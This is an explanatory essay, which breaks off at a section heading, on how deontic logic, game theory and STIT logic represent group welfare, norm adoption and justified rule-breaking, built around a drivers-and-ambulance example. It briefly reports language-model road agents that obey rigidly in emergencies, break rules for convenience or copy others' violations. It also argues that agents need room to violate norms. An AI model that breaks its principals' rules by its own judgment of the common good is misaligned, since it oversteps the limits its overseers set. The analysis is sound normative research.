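# Can existing formalisms represent common welfare, norm adoption and justified norm violation in agent decision-making?

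## What must an agent represent to break a rule for the common good?

Normative reasoning is reasoning about what one ought to do, may do and must not do. For an agent that acts among others (a person, a robot, a program that chooses its own actions), much of it concerns rules the group already has, such as traffic law or the order of a queue. Researchers have several ways of formalizing this reasoning. Deontic logic is the family of logics for obligation, permission and prohibition. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A normative multi-agent system is a system of interacting agents under explicit norms, which the agents can reason about, follow or break. More recently, researchers have built agents on large language models, which reason about rules in ordinary prose. Much of this work is about getting agents to comply. A harder case is an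 agent that knows and accepts a rule but justifiably breaks it for the good of the group.

### Two cars and an ambulance

The following example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Two drivers, Anna and Ben, are waiting side by side at a red light when an ambulance carrying a patient comes up behind them. It can get through only if both cars edge forward over the stop line. A driver who moves loses 2, whatever the other does, because they risk a fine and a scrape with crossing traffic. The patient gains 10 if both drivers move and nothing if only one does.

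A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one person. Here are the drivers' private payoffs, Anna's first:

| | Ben stays | Ben moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna stays** | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
| **Anna moves** | −2, 0 | −2, −2 |

Whether Ben stays or moves, Anna gets 0 by staying and −2 by moving. Staying is therefore a dominant action for her, which means it does better for her than any alternative, whatever the other players do. By the same reasoning, it is dominant for Ben. Both staying is also the only Nash equilibrium in this table. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own action.

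Now add up the payoffs of all three people, patient included:

| Total welfare | Ben stays | Ben moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna stays** | 0 | −2 |
| **Anna moves** | −2 | 6 |

If both drivers move, the outcome is worth 10 − 2 − 2 = 6, the best possible at this junction, but two drivers who each look after themselves will never both move.

Anna and Ben are both better off staying, and they have nothing to offer each other that would change that. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which two people who each pursue their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Here the loss falls on the person in the ambulance, who has no move in the game. Economists call such an effect on an outsider an externality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), the sociologist James Coleman thought that norms emerge in such situations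 to regulate the activity that produces the externality. At this junction, though, the most visible norm favours staying, which is the activity that causes the harm.

### Rules that agents can break

A norm is a rule for a group that specifies what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden in a situation, and that agents are able to break. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition. The norm at the junction forbids drivers from crossing the line on red.

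Whether real law forbids this move depends on the country. Rule 219 of Britain's Highway Code, in *Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)*, tells drivers to let an ambulance pass "while complying with all traffic signs". SECAmb's *Be Blue Light Aware*, from an English ambulance service, says that obstructing an emergency vehicle is an offence, but that drivers should not make way if they can do so only by breaking the law. ADAC's *Rettungsgasse bilden?*, a leaflet from the German motoring club, instead advises drivers at a red light to pull to the right and cross the stop line if necessary. A Bavarian court, BayObLG (2025), held that merely driving over the line does not yet amount to a red-light offence. The example follows the British version, in which Anna and Ben can make way only by breaking the rule.

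A sanction is a penalty or reward that follows the breaking or keeping of a norm. For example, the British motoring organisation RAC says a driver who jumps a red light, even at low speed to clear the way, could receive a £100 fine and three penalty points. In *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (2024), a sanction can respond to the keeping of a norm as well as to its violation. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008), in *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*, reserve the word for formal measures by agents whose task is to impose them, and do not count blame or exclusion as sanctions. The wider sense applies here.

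Dropping the fine for crossing the line would not fix the junction, but adding a penalty for blocking the ambulance could. In Zurich the emergency services ask drivers to edge carefully over the line on red, and tell them in a flyer from Stadt Zürich, the city administration, that they need not expect a fine even if the camera flashes. Suppose the expected fine was 1.5 of the 2 that Anna loses by moving. With the promise she still loses 0.5, and staying is still dominant because any loss above zero makes it so. If a penalty for blocking the ambulance meant that a driver lost 3 by staying and 2 by moving, moving would be dominant for both drivers. But a driver who moves for fear of the larger fine has not judged that the patient matters more than the line, and somebody must have foreseen the case, written the penalty and arranged to detect offenders.

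Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish norms, which agents can break, from constraints, which they cannot. Turning a norm into a constraint is called "regimenting" it. *Social rules for agent systems* (Mellema, Jensen and Dignum, 2020) gives the example of a school that forbids parking at its entrance and can put a barrier around the space. At the junction, the equivalent would be bollards that rise with the red light, or car software that does not include crossing on red among its options. Either would remove three of the four cells in each table, including the outcome worth 6.

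A designer who distrusts a car's judgement may sensibly make it unable to cross on red, which also stops it from crossing just to save time. Boella and colleagues argue, however, that norms are general directives, which cannot cover all cases or avoid all conflicts with other norms. Agents therefore need room to violate a norm when circumstances differ from those it was made for and compliance does the system no good. Slavkovik and colleagues worry that designers will rely too much on constraints as life moves into digital environments, where they are easier to impose than in a street. Whether a given system should allow violations depends on how often exceptional cases arise and how reliably the agent can recognise them.

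Recognition has already failed on real roads. On March 1, 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, as both the company and ambulance officials confirmed in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). The ambulance took another route, and city officials said the blockage did not affect patient care. Minutes later, according to The Austin Chronicle, firefighters found four or five Waymo cars stacked at an intersection with ambulances backing up behind them. Police and firefighters waved at the cars for several minutes, through several cycles of the light, but the cars moved only after the responders reached Waymo's remote assistance. A police lieutenant told city council members that such vehicles obey traffic signals more than they obey officers.

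This case resembles Anna and Ben's, but an officer's hand signal ordinarily overrides a traffic light, so the cars in Austin needed to recognize what kind of situation they were in, not break a rule. The incident doesn't show whether they could also have weighed a rule against a patient's life.

### Three models of one junction

Separating three representations of the same scene helps show what Anna, whether she is a person or a program, would need to represent to move for the right reason.

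Her individual model covers her own beliefs, options and payoffs. She believes that the light is red and that an ambulance is behind her. She can stay, with a payoff of 0, or move, with a payoff of −2. If she uses only this model, she stays.

Anna may stay even if she is unselfish. Suppose that she cares about the patient's gain as much as her own losses, and let *p* be the probability that Ben moves. If she moves, she loses 2 for certain and the patient gains 10 with probability *p*, so moving is worthwhile only if 10*p* > 2, or *p* > 0.2. If she thinks Ben is less likely to move than that, she stays.

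Anna estimates *p* from her social model, which represents what the others believe, want, expect and are likely to do. Ben may not have heard the siren, or he may have heard it and be afraid of the camera. He may also be willing to move but sure that Anna will stay, in which case he is running the same calculation about her. If both drivers care about total welfare, there are two Nash equilibria, both moving and both staying, and each is stable once the drivers expect it. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, distinguishes empirical expectations, about what others will do, from normative expectations, about what others think one ought to do. Anna could be right about one and wrong about the other, since Ben might think that every driver should make way and still expect that none will.

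A global model represents the group as one system, with its joint actions, its rules and its overall outcomes. Here it contains four joint actions, worth 6, 0, −2 and −2. Anna can use it to work out what *we* should do, which is for both to move, and then infer her own part. But an agent with only a global model would edge forward even if Ben were asleep at the wheel, and would lose 2 and achieve nothing. Anna therefore also needs the social model to predict whether Ben will move.

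These three labels are not standard. Game theorists put most of the individual model into a player's utilities, while agent programmers often describe it in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. For the social model, psychologists use the term "theory of mind", and Pacuit and Roy, in *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, use "epistemic game theory" for the study of how assumptions about players' beliefs and rationality affect their choices. The global model has no settled name. Economists rank its outcomes with a "social welfare function". Reasoning from the group's point of view is called "team reasoning", which has its own section in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. Multi-agent systems researchers call the model's rules a "normative system" and those who monitor and enforce them an "institution".

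The meaning of "norm" differs between the models. For Slavkovik and colleagues, a norm is a rule, which belongs in the global model. Many philosophers instead represent norms as equilibria that rest on people's expectations of one another, which places them in the social model. Mellema and colleagues point out that the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention is close to a Nash equilibrium: everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided that the others do. This explains well why people keep to one side of a pavement, but it fits the junction less well. Both payoff tables would be the same if there were no red light and the cost of 2 stood for wear on the tyres, so the tables represent the cost of moving but not the rule against it.

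### Five tests

To handle Anna's decision, a formalism should pass five tests. To pass each one, it has to express the relevant difference in its own vocabulary. Choosing numbers to produce an answer the modeller already knows is not enough, because any theory of choice will predict that Anna moves if the modeller gives her a payoff of +1 for moving.

1. Can it represent how others see the situation? Ben stays because he has not heard the siren, or he stays because he fears a fine. His behaviour is the same, but Anna should sound her horn in the first case and wave him forward in the second. The formalism also needs room for what Ben believes about Anna.

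2. Can it represent the group as a whole? Anna and Ben can clear the road together and neither can do it alone. It should be possible to state that *they* ought to make way, and then to ask what follows for Anna if Ben will not.

3. Can it represent common welfare, meaning how well the group as a whole fares by a stated rule for combining or comparing its members' outcomes? The choice of rule matters a good deal. Adding up favours both moving, 6 to 0. A rule that approves a change only if somebody gains and nobody loses cannot recommend it, since each driver loses 2. A rule that looks only at the lowest number in each outcome favours staying, 0 to −2. That last verdict seems perverse, and the reason is that the table lists changes, not how badly off each person was to begin with. The patient may well be the worst-off person at the junction either way.

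4. Can it represent the adoption of a norm, an agent's step from recognising that a norm exists to letting it guide its own goals or choices? Anna may know the stop-line rule only as a tourist knows a local custom. Or she may wait at the line at three in the morning, with no camera and no traffic. The formalism needs both states and the passage from one to the other. It must also keep norms apart from welfare. Plenty of social norms are harmful or inefficient, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and if a norm were by definition whatever serves the group, breaking one for the group's sake would be a contradiction.

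5. Can it tell a justified violation from an unjustified one? A justified violation is a deliberate one supported by reasons that the group, or an impartial judge, would accept. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a driverless taxi that speeds to arrive sooner, and another that speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency. Both break the same speed limit. Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, a study of simulated road users run by language models, list three ways in which behaviour under rules goes wrong: agents obey when a real emergency demands otherwise, they violate because it is convenient, and they copy one another's violations until breaking the rule is the new norm. A formalism that records only whether a violation took place will miss the agent that wrongly obeys in an emergency, since that agent breaks no rule, and it will lump a justified violation together with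 the convenient and the copied ones. The test has a difficult case inside it, too. Suppose Anna had good grounds to think it an even chance that Ben would move, so that her own move promised 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 on balance. She crosses the line, Ben stays put, and the patient gains nothing. She broke the rule to no effect, yet a fair judge might well excuse her the fine, and to do so the judge would have to go by what she had reason to expect.

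## Can deontic logic reason about rules that are broken or overridden?

A logic of norms has to distinguish a broken rule, which still applies, from an overridden one, which gives way to something more important. A justified violation resembles both, because the rule still applies but there is good reason to act against it. Deontic logicians have argued about such cases for sixty years, and many of their systems began as repairs to one older system.

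### Obligation as truth in ideal worlds

The older system is standard deontic logic, which adds one operator, O, to ordinary propositional logic. O*p* means that *p* is obligatory. With ¬ for "not", O¬*p* means that *p* is forbidden, and ¬O¬*p* means that *p* is permitted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives three principles for the operator:

- O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If it is obligatory that *p* implies *q*, and *p* is obligatory, then so is *q*.
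- O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- Every theorem of the logic is obligatory. This is a technical convenience, and few logicians defend it as a claim about duty.

Possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be, give the operator its meaning. A world is acceptable if everything obligatory happens in it, and O*p* is true when *p* holds in every acceptable world. The logic requires at least one acceptable world. This rules out conflicting obligations, because if *p* and ¬*p* were both obligatory, *p* would have to be both true and false in that world.

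Let *c* stand for "Anna crosses the line". The stop-line rule is then O¬*c*. O¬*c* and *c* can both be true, because the actual world need not be acceptable. Together they represent a violation, which the payoff tables could not do.

With the ambulance behind her, Anna also has a duty to cross, O*c*, and the logic cannot consistently represent both duties. Deleting the second principle does not help much, because the rest of the system still combines O*c* and O¬*c* into O(*c* ∧ ¬*c*), an obligation to bring about a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so everything becomes obligatory. Logicians call this deontic explosion. They can block it by forbidding the combination of obligations, but this also blocks reasonable inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who has made two incompatible promises. He also ought to visit Tom, and ought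 to hand over a letter if he does. Neither duty has anything to do with the promises, yet he can no longer conclude that he ought to hand over the letter.

### Chisholm's paradox at the stop line

Standard deontic logic also fails when no duties conflict but somebody has broken a rule. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm pointed this out in 1963 with a story about a man who ought to help his neighbours. The same puzzle arises at the junction without the ambulance. Suppose drivers should not use the horn needlessly, but anyone who does cross on red should sound it to warn the traffic. Let *h* stand for "Anna sounds her horn".

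1. Anna ought not to cross: O¬*c*
2. It ought to be that if she does not cross, she does not sound her horn: O(¬*c* → ¬*h*)
3. If she crosses, she ought to sound it: *c* → O*h*
4. She crosses: *c*

In English these four sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. In the logic they lead to a contradiction:

5. O¬*c* → O¬*h* (from 2, by the first principle)
6. O¬*h* (from 1 and 5)
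7. O*h* (from 3 and 4)
8. ¬O¬*h* (from 7, by the second principle)

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other. Premises 1 and 2 together imply that the horn is forbidden, while premises 3 and 4 together imply that it is required. Removing any one of the four premises makes the set consistent.

O stands outside the conditional in premise 2 and inside it in premise 3. Giving both premises the same form removes the contradiction, but one of them then follows from another premise. If premise 3 becomes O(*c* → *h*), it follows from premise 1 ("do not cross"), because a conditional counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. For the same reason, premise 1 also implies O(*c* → ¬*h*), along with every other instruction one could give to drivers who cross. If premise 2 becomes ¬*c* → O¬*h*, it follows from premise 4, so the fact that Anna crosses would alone prove a rule about what she should have done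 had she stayed.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* also rejects giving up the ban on conflicting obligations. Anna would face a dilemma about the horn that nothing in the English sentences suggests, and explosion would follow. The logic would also still yield O(¬*c* ∧ *h*), which requires her to stay behind the line and sound her horn to warn people that she is crossing it. Philosophers call this the pragmatic oddity.

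This problem arises because the model sorts worlds only into acceptable and unacceptable. Anna stays put in every acceptable world, so the model does not distinguish better ways of crossing from worse ones. Yet much of practical morality and law consists of contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once someone has broken another obligation. Examples include duties to apologise, pay a fine or limit the damage.

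### Ranking the worlds

The most popular repair replaces the two-way sorting with a ranking. O(*q*/*p*) means that *q* is obligatory given *p*, and it is true when *q* holds in all the best worlds in which *p* holds. Parent (2021), in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, shows with a model of four worlds that Chisholm's sentences are then consistent. Carried over to the junction, the ranking looks like this:

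| Rank | What happens |
|---|---|
| Best | Anna stays, horn silent |
| Middle | Anna stays and sounds the horn; Anna crosses and sounds the horn |
| Worst | Anna crosses, horn silent |

In the best world, Anna stays, so she ought not to cross. In the best world where she stays, she does not sound the horn, so given that she stays, she ought not to sound it. Of the two worlds where she crosses, the one with the horn is better, so given that she crosses, she ought to sound it. All of this remains true when she does cross.

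The driver cannot act on this conditional obligation. "Given that you cross, sound the horn" and "you are crossing" do not together imply that she ought to sound the horn, because an unconditional obligation depends on the best world overall, where the horn is silent. Some logicians therefore allow the inference only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can now change it. The inference is reasonable for a car already past the line. Without the restriction, the fact that a man will commit a crime would imply that he ought to commit it gently, even if he could still refrain.

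Carmo and Jones distinguish ideal from actual obligations. A person's firm decisions affect which obligations are actual. If Anna has made up her mind to cross, her ideal obligation is to stay and keep quiet, but her actual one is to sound the horn. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes duties too easy to escape, because as long as Anna can still change her mind, her duty to stay should guide her.

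Ranked worlds also have trouble with exceptions. "Do not cross" and "given an ambulance behind you, cross" can both be true, but together they imply O¬*a*, where *a* stands for "an ambulance is waiting behind Anna". Anna crosses in none of the best worlds overall. If one of those worlds contained an ambulance, it would also be one of the best ambulance-worlds, and Anna crosses in all of those. So none of the best worlds overall can contain an ambulance, which means there ought not to be one. A world in which nobody is ill may well be better than this one, but two rules about drivers should not be enough to prove it. The philosopher John Horty gives a similar example. If one should not eat with one's fingers, but should do so when served asparagus, it follows that one ought not to be served asparagus.

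### Telling an exception from a breach

*Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent, 2026) sets out to answer a broader complaint from Horty. Someone who learns "do not cross on red" assumes that the rule also holds in the rain and on Tuesdays. Ranked worlds do not support that inference, since Anna might cross in the best rainy worlds. But always allowing it would extend the rule to ambulances as well. People apply a rule as widely as they can until they learn of an exception. This reasoning is defeasible, which means that people may have to withdraw a previously sound conclusion when they learn something new.

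A defeasible logic needs a test for when one rule overrides another. Parent uses one with three conditions:

- The two rules demand incompatible things.
- The overriding rule applies in a narrower set of cases.
- It is possible to obey the general rule in the cases that the narrower one covers.

The rule "if the light is red and an ambulance is behind you, cross" overrides the general rule "if the light is red, do not cross" because it meets three conditions: the two rules conflict, the ambulance rule is narrower, and a driver with an ambulance behind her could still obey the general rule. The rule "if the light is red and you cross, cross slowly" also conflicts with the general rule and is also narrower, but it fails the third condition because a driver who is crossing cannot obey "do not cross". It is therefore a contrary-to-duty rule, which governs what to do when the general rule is broken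 and leaves that rule in force.

Some attempts to solve Chisholm's paradox with defeasible rules blur this distinction. In Daniel Bonevac's version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy examines, the fact that somebody has broken a promise takes precedence, so the duty not to apologise, which followed from the duty to keep the promise, can no longer be derived. The encyclopedia objects that the person who apologises has violated that duty, and nothing has defeated it. Similarly, a logic that withdraws "do not sound the horn" as soon as an impatient driver crosses treats her misconduct as an exception.

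Parent avoids the ban on asparagus and ambulances by ranking worlds twice, by how ideal they are and by how normal they are. An ambulance can then be unusual without being bad. For the ideal ranking, he adopts the logician James Delgrande's convention that a general rule is not violated in a world where somebody complies with a narrower rule that overrides it. A world where Anna crosses for the ambulance is then as good as one where there is no ambulance and she stays.

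This convention suits a legal code that contains the exception. It suits the British version of the example less well, because the law there has no such exception. If she crosses, she breaks a rule that applies to her, perhaps with an excellent reason. Delgrande's convention can describe her as blameless only by adding the exception, but then she no longer breaks a rule, so there is no violation to justify.

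### Norms as rules without truth values

Both the standard system and the ranked worlds treat obligations as sentences that are true or false, but many philosophers doubt that norms can be either. It may be true that British law contains the instruction "Do not cross", but the instruction itself is no more true than "shut the door". This raises a puzzle known as Jørgensen's dilemma. Logic studies which truths follow from which, so it is unclear how one norm can follow from another if norms have no truth value. *Deontic Logic* (Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues, 2013) explains that the usual answer is to reason about normative propositions, which describe what a given set of norms requires and can be true or false.

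Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, has this separation built in. A norm is a pair (*a*, *x*), read as "given *a*, it ought to be that *x*". The input is a set of facts, which trigger the pairs whose conditions they meet, and the output is the resulting obligations. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) defines the logic in enough detail to work through the junction.

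Let *r* stand for "the light is red", and let *a* now mean that an ambulance is waiting and can pass only if Anna crosses. (It can pass only if Ben crosses too, but the duties of groups need further logic.) There are two norms:

- (*r*, ¬*c*): on red, do not cross.
- (*a*, *c*): give way to the ambulance, which here means crossing.

The facts *r* and *a* trigger both norms, so the output contains both ¬*c* and *c*, and explosion again adds every other formula. The constrained version of the logic prevents this by using only the largest sets of norms whose joint output is consistent. Here there are two such sets, each containing one norm. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what all the sets yield, which is nothing beyond logical truths, so Anna gets no guidance. A credulous reasoner accepts whatever any set yields, and so concludes both that Anna ought to cross and that she ought to stay.

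Getting an answer requires a priority relation on the norms, which Broersen and colleagues describe as an intuitively appealing way to model how conflicts are resolved. If (*a*, *c*) ranks above (*r*, ¬*c*), the set containing the ambulance norm is preferred and the output is *c*, meaning that Anna ought to cross.

Suppose she does. Because the norms are still separate items on a list, a program can check each one against the facts. The first norm required ¬*c*, and *c* is true, so she broke it. She kept the second, which ranks higher. This is close to what a justified violation requires, and unlike Delgrande's convention, it keeps the broken rule on record.

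The check has to be a separate step, however, because the constrained logic discards the norm Anna broke once her crossing becomes a fixed fact that the output must respect. It handles Chisholm's paradox in the same way. It drops "do not cross", keeps the two horn rules and correctly derives the obligation to sound the horn. Steen notes that violated obligations are missing from the output even though they are in principle still in force.

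Constrained input/output logic also has no known proof theory (a set of rules for deriving its conclusions step by step), and *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) describes proof systems for the whole family as still at an early stage. Computing what is obligatory is hard in the worst case and, on standard assumptions, harder than in the unconstrained version. This hardly matters with two traffic rules, but it could with large rule sets, such as an existing knowledge base that encodes much of the European Union's data protection regulation in a variant of this logic. Steen's program, *rio*, computes a finite summary of everything that is obligatory in a situation. Earlier procedures could only check specific obligations, so an agent in an unfamiliar situation might have missed an important one that nobody had thought to check.

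The most serious limitation for Anna may be that obligations exist only as outputs of the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unclear how to put them inside larger statements or how to combine the system with logics of knowledge. Anna needs to reason about one such statement, "Ben believes that he ought to stay", before she can judge whether he will move.

### Rules that change

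So far the list of norms has been fixed. Real authorities add to it, often without checking what they said before. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, study an assistant that has to follow one person's changing wishes about her privacy. A woman says that nobody may see her medical records, later that her husband may know her prescriptions, and so on. The assistant decides which statement wins by comparing how broad they are and which came first. The paper proves four theorems, here moved to the junction:

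| What the authority has said | Result |
|---|---|
| "Do not cross on red", and later "You may cross on red for an ambulance" | The permission creates an exception |
| The same two statements in the opposite order | The ban cancels the permission |
| A broad permission to cross, and a narrower ban, in either order | The ban creates an exception |
| "Do not cross on red" and "Make way for ambulances", in either order | The ban wins where they overlap |

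Together, the theorems guarantee that the assistant never infers that an act is both permissible and impermissible. Olson and colleagues also tested a program, SocialBot, on 1,536 synthetic dialogues covering all types of conflict, and it answered every question correctly. The test involved only one kind of action, sharing a person's preferences.

The system guarantees consistent answers, but they can still be bad. According to the second row, an authority that repeats "do not cross on red" cancels the ambulance exception it made earlier. The fourth row covers the original conflict at the junction, since a driver can make way without crossing a line and can cross a line without making way. The ban wins, so Anna stays and the patient loses 10. Letting the ban win is a sensible default for medical records, where revealing too little usually does less harm than revealing too much, but it is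 harmful when an ambulance is waiting at a junction. The system also reduces "you must" to "you may", so even a clear order to make way would only permit Anna to move.

### Where does the priority come from?

The overlap is also a problem for Parent's test. The ambulance rule overrode the stop-line rule only because it included the words "if the light is red and", which made it the narrower of the two. Whoever added those words had already decided which rule should win. Without them, the rule is "if an ambulance is behind you, make way", which is neither narrower nor broader than "if the light is red, do not cross", so neither rule overrides the other.

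Input/output logic makes this more explicit because the priority is specified separately. Ranking the red light above the ambulance yields the advice in Britain's Highway Code, while the reverse ranking yields the German motoring club's advice. Both derivations are equally valid. The logic can usefully show that the two countries disagree about how to rank the two norms, but it gives no reason to prefer either ranking, and the derivation uses neither the patient's 10 nor the drivers' losses of 2.

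In practice, people supply the missing information by hand. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a thesis on agents that learn to follow norms, Alcaraz (2026) observes that users often have to write out the norms themselves, and that finding the reasons that suspend or reinstate a norm may be even harder. Alcaraz proposes an algorithm that extracts these reasons automatically from decisions advisers have already made. This saves the designer some work, but the advisers still had to decide whether the ambulance mattered more than the light.

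## Can deontic logic express what a group ought to do?

Neither Anna nor Ben can let the ambulance through alone, so the duty to make way seems to belong to the pair. Standard deontic logic cannot express this, because its operator O applies to what ought to happen and does not specify who has to make it happen. STIT logic, short for "seeing to it that", adds a way to specify who.

### Choices as sets of outcomes

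In STIT logic an agent chooses a set of possible outcomes, and the other agents' choices determine which of them occurs. The junction has four outcomes, one for each cell of the welfare table. Anna's choice to move is the set of two outcomes in the bottom row, and Ben's choice to move is the set of two in the right-hand column. A group's choice is the overlap of its members' choices, so if both move, the result is the outcome worth 6, the only one in both sets. The logic also assumes that every combination of choices is possible, so nothing Anna does now can remove one of Ben's options.

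An agent sees to it that φ if φ is true in every outcome in the chosen set. Write [A]φ for "Anna sees to it that φ" and [A,B]φ for "Anna and Ben together see to it that φ". When both cars move, Anna sees to it that her own car is over the line. She doesn't see to it that the ambulance gets through, because her choice also contains an outcome in which Ben stays. The pair does see to it. So this formula is not valid:

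[A,B]φ → ([A]φ ∧ [B]φ)

The philosopher Christopher Kutz found that puzzling, because a true conjunction normally has true parts. In *The irreducibility of collective obligations*, Tamminga and Hindriks (2019) in effect answer that "Anna and Ben" here names one group, so the left-hand side is not a conjunction.

The definition is broad enough that everyone sees to it that 2 + 2 = 4, since that holds in every outcome. Some versions of the logic therefore also require that φ was avoidable. The definition also implies that if Anna sounds her horn, any group that includes her sees to it that the horn sounds, even if the other members do nothing.

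### Obligation by dominance

John Horty brought obligation into this framework and, in the chapter *Group Oughts* (2001), extended it from single agents to groups. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, set out his definition for one agent, which runs as follows:

- Every outcome has a number for its value to the agents as a whole.
- One choice dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the others do, and better in at least one case.
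- A choice is optimal if no other available choice dominates it.
- An agent ought to see to it that φ if every optimal choice guarantees φ.

In the welfare table, if Ben stays, Anna's moving gives −2 and her staying gives 0. If Ben moves, her moving gives 6 and her staying gives −2. Neither choice dominates the other, so both are optimal, and Anna has no duty to move and no duty to stay. The same goes for Ben. The pair has four choices, and no other driver's choice affects the result, so its optimal choice is the one with the highest value. Anna and Ben together therefore ought to see to it that both cars move, although neither individually has a duty to move.

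This result depends on Anna losing 2 if she moves and Ben does not. Tamminga and Hindriks work with "deontic game models", which are games in which each outcome has a single score instead of a payoff for each player. The score is 1 if the outcome is ideal and 0 if it is not. Suppose only both moving is ideal. Then Anna's moving does as well as staying if Ben stays (0 each) and better if he moves (1 against 0), so each driver has a duty to move after all. Counting both staying as ideal too would remove the drivers' duties, but it would also remove the pair's. There is no assignment of ones and zeros under which the pair must move but neither driver has to. But the definitions only compare scores, so they work just as well with the graded numbers.

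Logicians have also built models of this kind that specify whose interest the ranking serves. Sentences then have the form "in the interest of group F, group G ought to see to it that φ", and the people who act need not be the people who benefit. If a group's interest is the sum of its members' payoffs, the junction yields these duties:

| Whose interest counts | Anna's duty | The pair's duty |
|---|---|---|
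| Anna's | Stay | Anna stays, Ben does either |
| The two drivers' | Stay | Both stay |
| The patient's | Move | Both move |
| All three people's | None | Both move |

If only the patient's interest counts, Anna has a duty to move, because moving cannot harm the patient and may help. She no longer has this duty once her own possible loss also counts.

### Can individual duties replace the pair's?

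Individualists about moral responsibility hold that statements about what a group ought to do reduce to statements about what its members ought to do. Collectivists deny this. Tamminga and Hindriks argue for collectivism while granting individualists that a group is just a set of people and that a group action is just a combination of individual actions.

Even so, a group can have a duty when its members have none, as the pair does at the junction. A member can also have a duty that the group lacks. Suppose that nobody has called the ambulance yet and that one call is enough. Calling dominates not calling for Anna, since her call is needed if Ben doesn't make one and harmless if he does, so she ought to call. But the pair has no duty to see to it that *Anna* calls, because a call from Ben would do as well.

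However, Tamminga and Hindriks prove that if a group ought to see to it that φ, none of its subgroups, including individual members, ought to see to it that φ is false. The duties of groups that merely overlap can conflict. In one of their examples, a man is drowning far from the beach. Angela and Bob can save him by swimming out together, and Bob and Charlotte can save him with a motorized dinghy that only Charlotte can operate. Angela and Bob as a group ought to swim, but Bob and Charlotte as a group ought not to, so Bob cannot do his part in both duties. The group of all three has no duty either way about swimming.

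An individualist cannot reconstruct the pair's duty from each driver's conditional duties. Given that Ben moves, Anna ought to move, but given that he stays, she ought to stay. The same holds for Ben, depending on what Anna does. If both stay, they fulfil all these conditional duties while the ambulance waits.

More elaborate combinations fail too, as a small change to the welfare table shows. If the 6 and the 0 are swapped, both staying becomes the best outcome. Each driver has the same options and abilities as before. Neither choice dominates, so neither driver has a duty, and the conditional duties are also the same. Yet the pair ought to move under the old table and stay under the new one. A sentence that mentions only the actions, abilities and duties of individuals has the same truth value under both tables, so it cannot be equivalent to a sentence about what the pair ought to do.

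In *An impossibility result on methodological individualism*, Duijf, Tamminga and Van De Putte (2021) study an established logic that covers every combination of the actions, omissions, abilities and obligations of finitely many individuals. They prove that it cannot express the statement that a group of two or more performs a morally admissible group action. Tamminga had announced a similar theorem in an abstract for Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Workshop on Collective Responsibility, Joint Action, and Participation*, where he wrote that he was proving, rather than arguing, that individualism is false within the logic in question.

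The theorem rules out translating the pair's duty into individual duties, but it doesn't show that the pair's duty rests on anything beyond facts about individuals. The 6 in the welfare table is the sum of what three individuals gain and lose, and anyone allowed to refer to each person's payoff in each cell can tell the two tables apart and work out the pair's duty.

### What Anna owes as a member

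The pair's duty is of little use if Anna can't work out from it what to do. Tamminga and Hindriks therefore introduce member obligations. The members of a group adopt a plan of one or more of the group's optimal actions, and each member then has an obligation to do their part of an action in the plan. If the plan is that both cars move, Anna fulfils her member obligation by moving. If she stays, she violates it, even though staying is one of her individually optimal actions. Conversely, in the phone call example, if the plan is for Ben to call, Anna fulfils her member obligation by leaving the call to him, even though individually she ought to call.

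Some plans do not work even if everyone follows them. Suppose Angela and Bob can save the drowning man if they both swim or both take the boat, and they adopt a plan that allows either. If Angela swims and Bob takes the boat, each has followed the plan, but the man drowns. Tamminga and Hindriks therefore require a plan to be closed, meaning that any mixture of the members' parts must itself be one of the actions in the plan. If every member does their part in a closed plan, the group is certain to fulfil its duty. A plan with only one group action, such as "both move", is always closed.

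An individualist could reply that member obligations are obligations of individuals, so perhaps group obligations can be reduced to them. Tamminga and Hindriks answer that Anna can find her member obligation only by first working out what the pair ought to do, which takes team reasoning. Member obligations also don't match group obligations perfectly. If Angela and Bob plan to swim and then both take the boat, they save the man and so fulfil the group's duty, although neither has followed the plan.

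This answer is convincing against anyone who wants to do without group duties altogether. It does not rule out the milder individualist view that only individuals ever have to act on a duty, and that some of their duties refer to a group. In practice, on both views, an agent at the junction such as Anna needs the global model before she can identify her own part.

### What adopting a plan changes

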